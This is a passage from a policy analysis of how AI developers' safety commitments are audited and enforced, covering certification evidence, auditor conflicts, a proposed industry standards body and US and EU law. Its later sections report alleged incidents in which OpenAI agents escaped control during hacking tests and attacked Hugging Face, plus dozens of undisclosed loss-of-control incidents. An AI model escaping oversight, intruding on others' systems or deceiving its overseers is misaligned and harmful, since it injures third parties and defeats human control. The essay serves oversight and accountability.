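Responsible Care addressed one of the main criticisms by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 to compare members with other chemical plants, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

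These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little reason to expect an outside auditor to make up for a weak commitment. One likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether companies had management systems, as ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers do, not whether emissions were below a set level.

King later summarised what successful programmes share in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. They discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and have a forum for negotiating new rules. Of these, certification supplies at most the clear and impartial evaluation.

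### Privacy seals on websites

A certificate can even be a sign of worse conduct. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically checked sites for junk mail, spyware and other problems. By this measure, 5.4% of the 924 certified sites in his sample were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 uncertified sites.

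Edelman explains this by adverse selection, in which the people who most want a product are the ones the seller should be most wary of. A seal is especially useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. A certifier that checks applicants carefully will reject such sites, but TRUSTe relied mainly on the sites' own statements and on complaints from users, and it reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. The sites it certified also paid its fees, so it lost money when it turned one away. By SiteAdvisor's later measure, none of the 28 sites TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it had certified by January 2006.

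TRUSTe objected to judging sites by SiteAdvisor's ratings, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman named had appeared on its customer list by mistake and had never been certified. The objection to the ratings has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week, which SiteAdvisor would count against the site. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe in general, whatever TRUSTe's rules covered.

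A rival seal programme, BBBOnLine, checked applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The sample is small, however, and chance alone would produce a result this good about 7% of the time. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new ones. A strict certifier can lose business to a lax one even if its seal is worth more.

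### Would the same methods work for AI?

Adverse selection is a bigger danger for the many small companies that sell AI products than for OpenAI or Google, whose records outsiders already follow closely. For the largest developers, the greater risk comes from how they choose their auditors. The Joint Commitment lets each company hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

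| What changed in Gujarat | A version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | An outside body assigns evaluators from a list | Few evaluators are qualified, and some already work with particular developers |
| Central payment at a fixed rate | Developers pay into a common fund | Audits differ so much in size that one flat fee would not suit them |
| Unannounced back-checks | A second team repeats part of the work | The second team needs the same confidential access |
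| Pay for accuracy | A bonus when the second team confirms the result | Competent assessors may honestly disagree |

The table leaves out the regulator, which the trial did not change. The Joint Commitment has no equivalent regulator, since nobody has announced a penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

#### Payment and choice

An auditor with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an evaluator of the most advanced AI models may have only two or three possible clients and could lose much of its income if one left. A company can therefore encourage favourable reports without asking for them, by renewing the contracts of evaluators who write them.

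Central payment would reduce this pressure but not remove it. An evaluator who accepts no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's models, records and employees. A developer that dislikes a report could offer less access the next year, and the evaluator may soften the report to avoid this. Under random assignment, the developer would have to give the same access to whichever evaluator it was assigned. This would be hard to arrange without a law, because developers would have to give access to evaluators they had not chosen, who might also work for their competitors.

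#### Staff who change sides

People who can test the most advanced models can often get jobs building them, so an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. Friendly relations alone may also cause bias. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Embedded evaluators, who work alongside the people they assess, are particularly exposed to this bias.

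A ban on people moving between developers and evaluators would worsen the shortage of evaluators, since working at a developer is one of the best ways to learn where problems might be hidden. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year wait before evaluators can join a company they have assessed. American accounting law has a similar rule for auditors who take senior finance jobs at a client. Evaluators could also publish their past employers, shareholdings and job offers.

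Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American AI developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. These companies have the expertise, but one might exaggerate a rival's faults, or overlook them in the hope that the rival will do the same. It would also learn a lot about the rival's next product.

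#### Back-checks and unsettled measures

Back-checks look like the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A second team that rereads a fifth of what an auditor read is very likely to catch a careless one. Suppose an auditor reads 2,000 of Example AI's conversations and overlooks 20 false reports. If a second team rereads a random 400 of those conversations, it will find four of the overlooked false reports on average, and the chance that it will find none is only about 1%.

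This works because the honesty clause has a definite meaning and the conversations don't change. Gujarat's engineers likewise had a standard way to measure particles in smoke, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would work against its developer. Two teams could reach different conclusions about that without either being careless or dishonest. Paying for agreement could even lead evaluators to report what they expected the second team to find instead of what they thought was true.

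For questions like these, a back-check could at least show whether the first team ran the tests it described, reported the unfavourable results and disclosed any limits on its access.

### Should auditors need accreditation?

Accreditation is a formal check by an outside authority that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues for wider use of accreditation (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). As the article discloses, Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably benefit if more companies needed them.

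Her main point is that the Joint Commitment doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls, which would then be judging its own work. The other might limit the assessment to subjects where it expected to do well, and customers might then mistake the result for an endorsement of the whole system.

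Desai wants assessors to disclose business relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. She also wants minimum qualifications, because someone experienced in either model behavior or auditing a company's internal controls may know little about the other. As an example of combining the two, she cites a joint service from AIUC, which certifies AI agents, and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The service adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to a standard examination of a company's controls.

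Much of this is sensible, and publishing conflicts of interest would take little effort. But while accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to do an audit, it does much less to stop qualified auditors who have a reason to falsify their reports. Auditors in Gujarat had the required degrees and certificates, and they still falsified reports when the factories chose and paid them.

Accreditation could also keep out some of the best evaluators. A small research group might have found more serious faults in AI models than any accounting firm, but lack the staff to document its procedures as an accreditation body expects. One solution would be to accredit people for particular tasks, so that specialists could test models while an accredited firm checked the developer's records. Desai herself warns that assessments must not become so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

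### Who would check the auditors?

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit organisation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Desai's proposal for independent quality reviews would bring part of this arrangement to AI. A full equivalent would also need powers to see an auditor's working papers, repeat some of the work and bar an auditor who had hidden bad results.

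Such a body needs standards to compare the audits with. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent board to write audit methods and keep them up to date. They argue that fixed standards for AI are harmful as well as insufficient, because inconsistent standards multiply, go out of date and are ignored. ChatGPT's underlying model and what it could do with images both changed in less than a year, so a test written for the first version would have missed much of what users could do with the later ones.

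The technology around a model can also change. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which ran several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this. They therefore want auditors to examine both the finished model and how a company collects data, trains models and monitors them after release. They also want people whom AI systems might harm to help decide what auditors examine.

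Manheim and colleagues acknowledge the danger that an industry will capture its regulators. The board's revisions would therefore need the same safeguards, such as published reasons, as a company's changes to its commitments.

### The proposed industry standards body

The largest developers have discussed setting up an organisation of their own. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would test the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that, within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

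The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for both ideas, is a private nonprofit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Membership is not really voluntary, because a firm generally has to belong to deal with the public. Expulsion can therefore put a firm out of business.

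By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were holding talks about creating an AI standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks began before Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 28 September, Stan (2026) reported the body's planned name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. As of early December, the Standards Authority is not known to have opened, published any rules or named its members.

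#### Arguments for and against industry control

The companies know more about their models than anyone else, and testing the models takes expensive computers and scarce experts. Hassabis wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry" for this reason. An industry body could also change its tests faster than a legislature could change a law. The companies also have some reason to be strict with each other, because one developer's disaster could damage them all, as the Bhopal disaster damaged the chemical industry.

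King and Lenox point out a weakness in this last argument. A trade association can protect its members' reputation by improving either their conduct or the public's opinion of them, and the second may be cheaper. An AI standards body could improve public opinion of its members without improving their conduct by publishing only their successes.

Competitors have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so it also has an interest in the outcome, but safety rules could still favor large developers. Google might easily afford a required $5 million test before each release, while a start-up might not, even if its model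 was less dangerous.

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. If Meta did not join, a voluntary body would have no authority over one of the largest developers.

The comparison with FINRA is also weakest here, because an AI company that left or was expelled from a voluntary body could still release its models. The body would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, even if it used FINRA's inspection methods. Competition law may also limit how far companies can punish each other, and King and Lenox note that it often restricts penalties by trade associations. To have FINRA's power, the body would probably need a law requiring companies to join it or get its approval before releasing a model.

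Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, and a requirement to fix the faults. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly argues that a FINRA-style regulator's success will depend on its design.

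Developers could fund audits without controlling them. A law could require every large developer to pay into a fund according to its size, while a board without a developer majority assigned the auditors and commissioned the back-checks. Developers could still advise on the tests, but they couldn't choose a lenient auditor or cut the budget after a bad report. A government agency would need the power to act on the findings, for example by delaying a release. Otherwise, audits would report problems more accurately, but developers might have no stronger reason to fix them.

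## What happens when a company breaks a published commitment?

An auditor can report a broken promise but usually can't punish the company. Courts and regulators sometimes can, even when the promise was voluntary, because a published commitment can mislead customers or investors or become part of a contract. California also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

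| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order to stop, and fines for breaking the order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and repayment; in officials' suits, also up to $2,500 per violation |
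| Contract | The customer that signed it | The promise was part of the contract, and the company broke it | Damages or loss of the contract |
| US government purchases | The agency; for false claims, also the Justice Department or a whistleblower | A breach of contract; for false claims, that the company knowingly misled the government about something that affected payment | Loss of the contract; for false claims, triple damages and a penalty per claim |
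| Securities law | The SEC; investors who lost money | A false statement that mattered to investors and, in fraud cases, knowledge or recklessness | Fines or damages |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general | The company broke its own safety framework or another duty in the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | A breach of the duties on general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

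### When a broken promise is deceptive

Consumer law punishes companies for misleading people, and a company can break a promise without having misled anyone. For example, it may have intended to keep the promise when it made it. The FTC would have to show that the promise was misleading, perhaps because the company never meant to keep it or continued to advertise it after abandoning it.

The legal consequences depend heavily on the wording. Courts rarely treat "we put users first" as a factual claim, because nobody could prove it false. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent is legally riskier, because it describes what the company does now. If internal records showed that staff bonuses depended on the length of conversations, a prosecutor could argue that the statement was false. OpenAI's Model Spec would be harder to use in court, because OpenAI acknowledges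 that its models don't fully follow it.

Even a clear breach of a published commitment can be hard to prosecute as deception. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, but it also published the model's dishonesty score. A prosecutor would have to show that the limit misled customers even though they could have looked up the score, and that they cared about a test of lying when they chose a coding tool. xAI would probably have faced more legal risk if it had hidden the score.

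The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the company, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2012, for example, Facebook paid no fine when it settled allegations that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the resulting order.

State officials can seek penalties sooner. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants. The total came from more than 200,000 violations at $1,250 each.

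Investors can sue over false statements too, including when they buy shares in a private company, but they have often lost when the statement was a general promise of good conduct. Hewlett-Packard's investors sued after its chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that such a code is "inherently aspirational". A company takes a greater risk when it states a false figure or result. If Example AI told investors that its assistant had passed an honesty audit that it had failed, the company would struggle to defend the statement as an aspiration.

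### Contracts and government purchases

A customer can avoid most of these difficulties by writing the promise into a contract. A bank could copy Example AI's honesty clause into its agreement and add a price reduction for every quarter the assistant fails to meet it. The bank would then have to prove only the failure, not that anybody was deceived. The bank's own customers normally couldn't enforce the clause, because they didn't sign the contract. Ordinary users are also in a weak position, because AI companies' standard terms usually disclaim accuracy and limit damages.

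The US government has more bargaining power than most customers. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for factual information, and to be ideologically neutral. Chan notes that the accompanying guidance lets agencies ask vendors what they have done that affects the accuracy of their models' answers. The order also tells agencies to put these requirements in their contracts. If a vendor still doesn't comply after a reasonable time to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

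The order sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong. Every large language model sometimes gives false answers, so an agency could find any vendor in breach, or none, depending on how strictly it read "truthful". An agency could fix this by stating a test and a pass mark in the contract.

A vendor that lies about its compliance faces a bigger risk under the False Claims Act. If it knowingly told an agency that its model had passed a required test it had failed, and the agency paid as a result, the government could recover three times its losses. An employee who exposed the lie could sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. No AI developer is known to have faced such a case over a model's truthfulness.

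### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, New York's governor signed the state's equivalent, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The main duties in both apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

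| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same, but it must describe the company's methods "in detail" |
| Changes | Publish a material change and the reason within 30 days | The same |
| New models | Publish a report by the release date, with summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The same |
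| False statements | None that are materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
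| Risks from internal use | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | No section on whistleblowers, though other laws still apply |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

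Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. New York's law bars private suits over violations, though a whistleblower in California can sue an employer who retaliates. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contact details and to pay for the office that supervises them.

Both laws mainly cover catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model's escape from control. A chatbot that flatters its users or lies about having saved their files would normally fall outside these laws. Enforcement of promises about honesty and engagement therefore depends mostly on consumer law and contracts, although California's companion-chatbot law also covers a few product features.

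SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrow. They cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered a breach might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. Because SB 53 makes it a violation for a company to break its framework, the general law may protect employees who report such a breach.

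California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will learn little from them. California is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York from 2028, but customers won't be able to tell from the summaries which company had an incident.

### The Hugging Face lawsuits

California is not known to have fined any company under SB 53. Its first large case about AI safety promises relies on older law. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance.

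OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, but the state's other claims are still allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the break-in it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and gave investigators little beyond public information and redacted documents.

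Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges about 700 agents took part in the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Leaving incidents out is not necessarily deceptive, but the state's case would be stronger if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were all of them.

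In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence against the deception claim, because their problems don't make OpenAI's statements true. It is more relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable.

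The alleged promise of constant oversight is probably the easiest to test. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight of these tests, that delay would be strong evidence that it broke the promise. Whether it broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be much more debatable. The public-nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, since it concerns harm to rights that the public shares.

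The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The maximum penalty would depend on how the court counted violations, ranging from $400,000 in total if it counted 80 incidents to $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

#### Why SB 53 was a poor fit

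Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 had not covered the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. SB 53 is much narrower than an earlier Wiener bill that the governor vetoed. The California State Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach".

The duty to report incidents, for example, can be hard to apply. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack. An attack could also count if it caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe, but this one exposed only five customer datasets. The incident would also count if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a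 test designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion applied.

Even if the attack was not a reportable incident, the state could seek a penalty under other parts of SB 53 if OpenAI had broken its published framework or made a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted California to toughen the law, which the company had originally opposed.

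#### Private suits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI over the attack on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

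The nonprofit doesn't need to prove that OpenAI broke a promise, because hacking is illegal whatever a company has published. An earlier private case in Hawaii directly concerned OpenAI's safety commitments. MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on constitutional grounds. The plaintiff, Tamlyn Hunt, replied that Congress had left the states free to regulate AI.

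### Why the law may reward a weaker framework

Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. The first has promised to stop training if a model passes a certain hacking test, and the second has promised to "consider appropriate measures". Both models pass the test, and both companies keep training. Under SB 53, the first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, even though it took the same risk.

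A company's lawyers can foresee this and advise it to promise less. Gallagher sees the thinner framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 as an example. An audit wouldn't solve the problem, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document it had designed to be easy to follow.

The small penalty makes the law less of a deterrent. Gallagher cites reports from earlier in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. It might still lose customers if it were found to have broken the law, and fines for several violations would add up, but a fine of this size is unlikely to decide whether it releases a model.

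California's law limits how little a company can promise. A framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. But the company only has to describe its "approach" to each one. Regulators could insist on more detail, and Ziosi and colleagues list how much to require among the decisions that will shape how the law works. New York's wording gives its regulators a stronger basis for asking for more detail.

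There is a good argument for letting companies decide the substance of their commitments for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has made a similar case. A fixed safety test written into law in 2025 might already be useless. SB 53 also gives legislators evidence they can use to write better rules later. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in July 2026.

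Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think the regulated companies should either. American accounting does it another way, where an independent nonprofit writes the rules and the SEC oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies would need protection from the same incentive to write weak rules, because developers might choose whichever body had the easiest ones.

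Congress could also remove the state laws without replacing them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, minimum standards or independent verification. If Congress did this, a developer could again break its framework without violating a law on frameworks, though it might still be liable for deceiving customers or investors.

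### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their own frameworks promise. A developer that doesn't sign the voluntary code of practice has the same duties but must show by other means that it complies. A weak company framework might satisfy SB 53, but it would not excuse a developer from these duties.

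Signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under Measure 7.1 of that chapter, signatories give the AI Office the model specs for covered models, which lets regulators compare what a developer intended with what it tested. Chan explains that the code may also require a developer to document how well its model follows parts of the spec, but only those connected with a severe risk. The code names harmful manipulation as one of these risks, so rules against deceiving or manipulating people could qualify, but a rule on expressing uncertainty about exam answers probably wouldn't. Chan's example is a rule that a model should obey the law, which the code doesn't connect with any of its named risks.

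The Act's duties on these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, question the developer, and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer, taking into account any commitments the developer made under the code.

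A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission is not known to have fined anyone under these rules yet. It may be reluctant to impose the maximum on a company that signed the code and made an honest mistake, since punishing signatories harshly would give others a reason not to sign.
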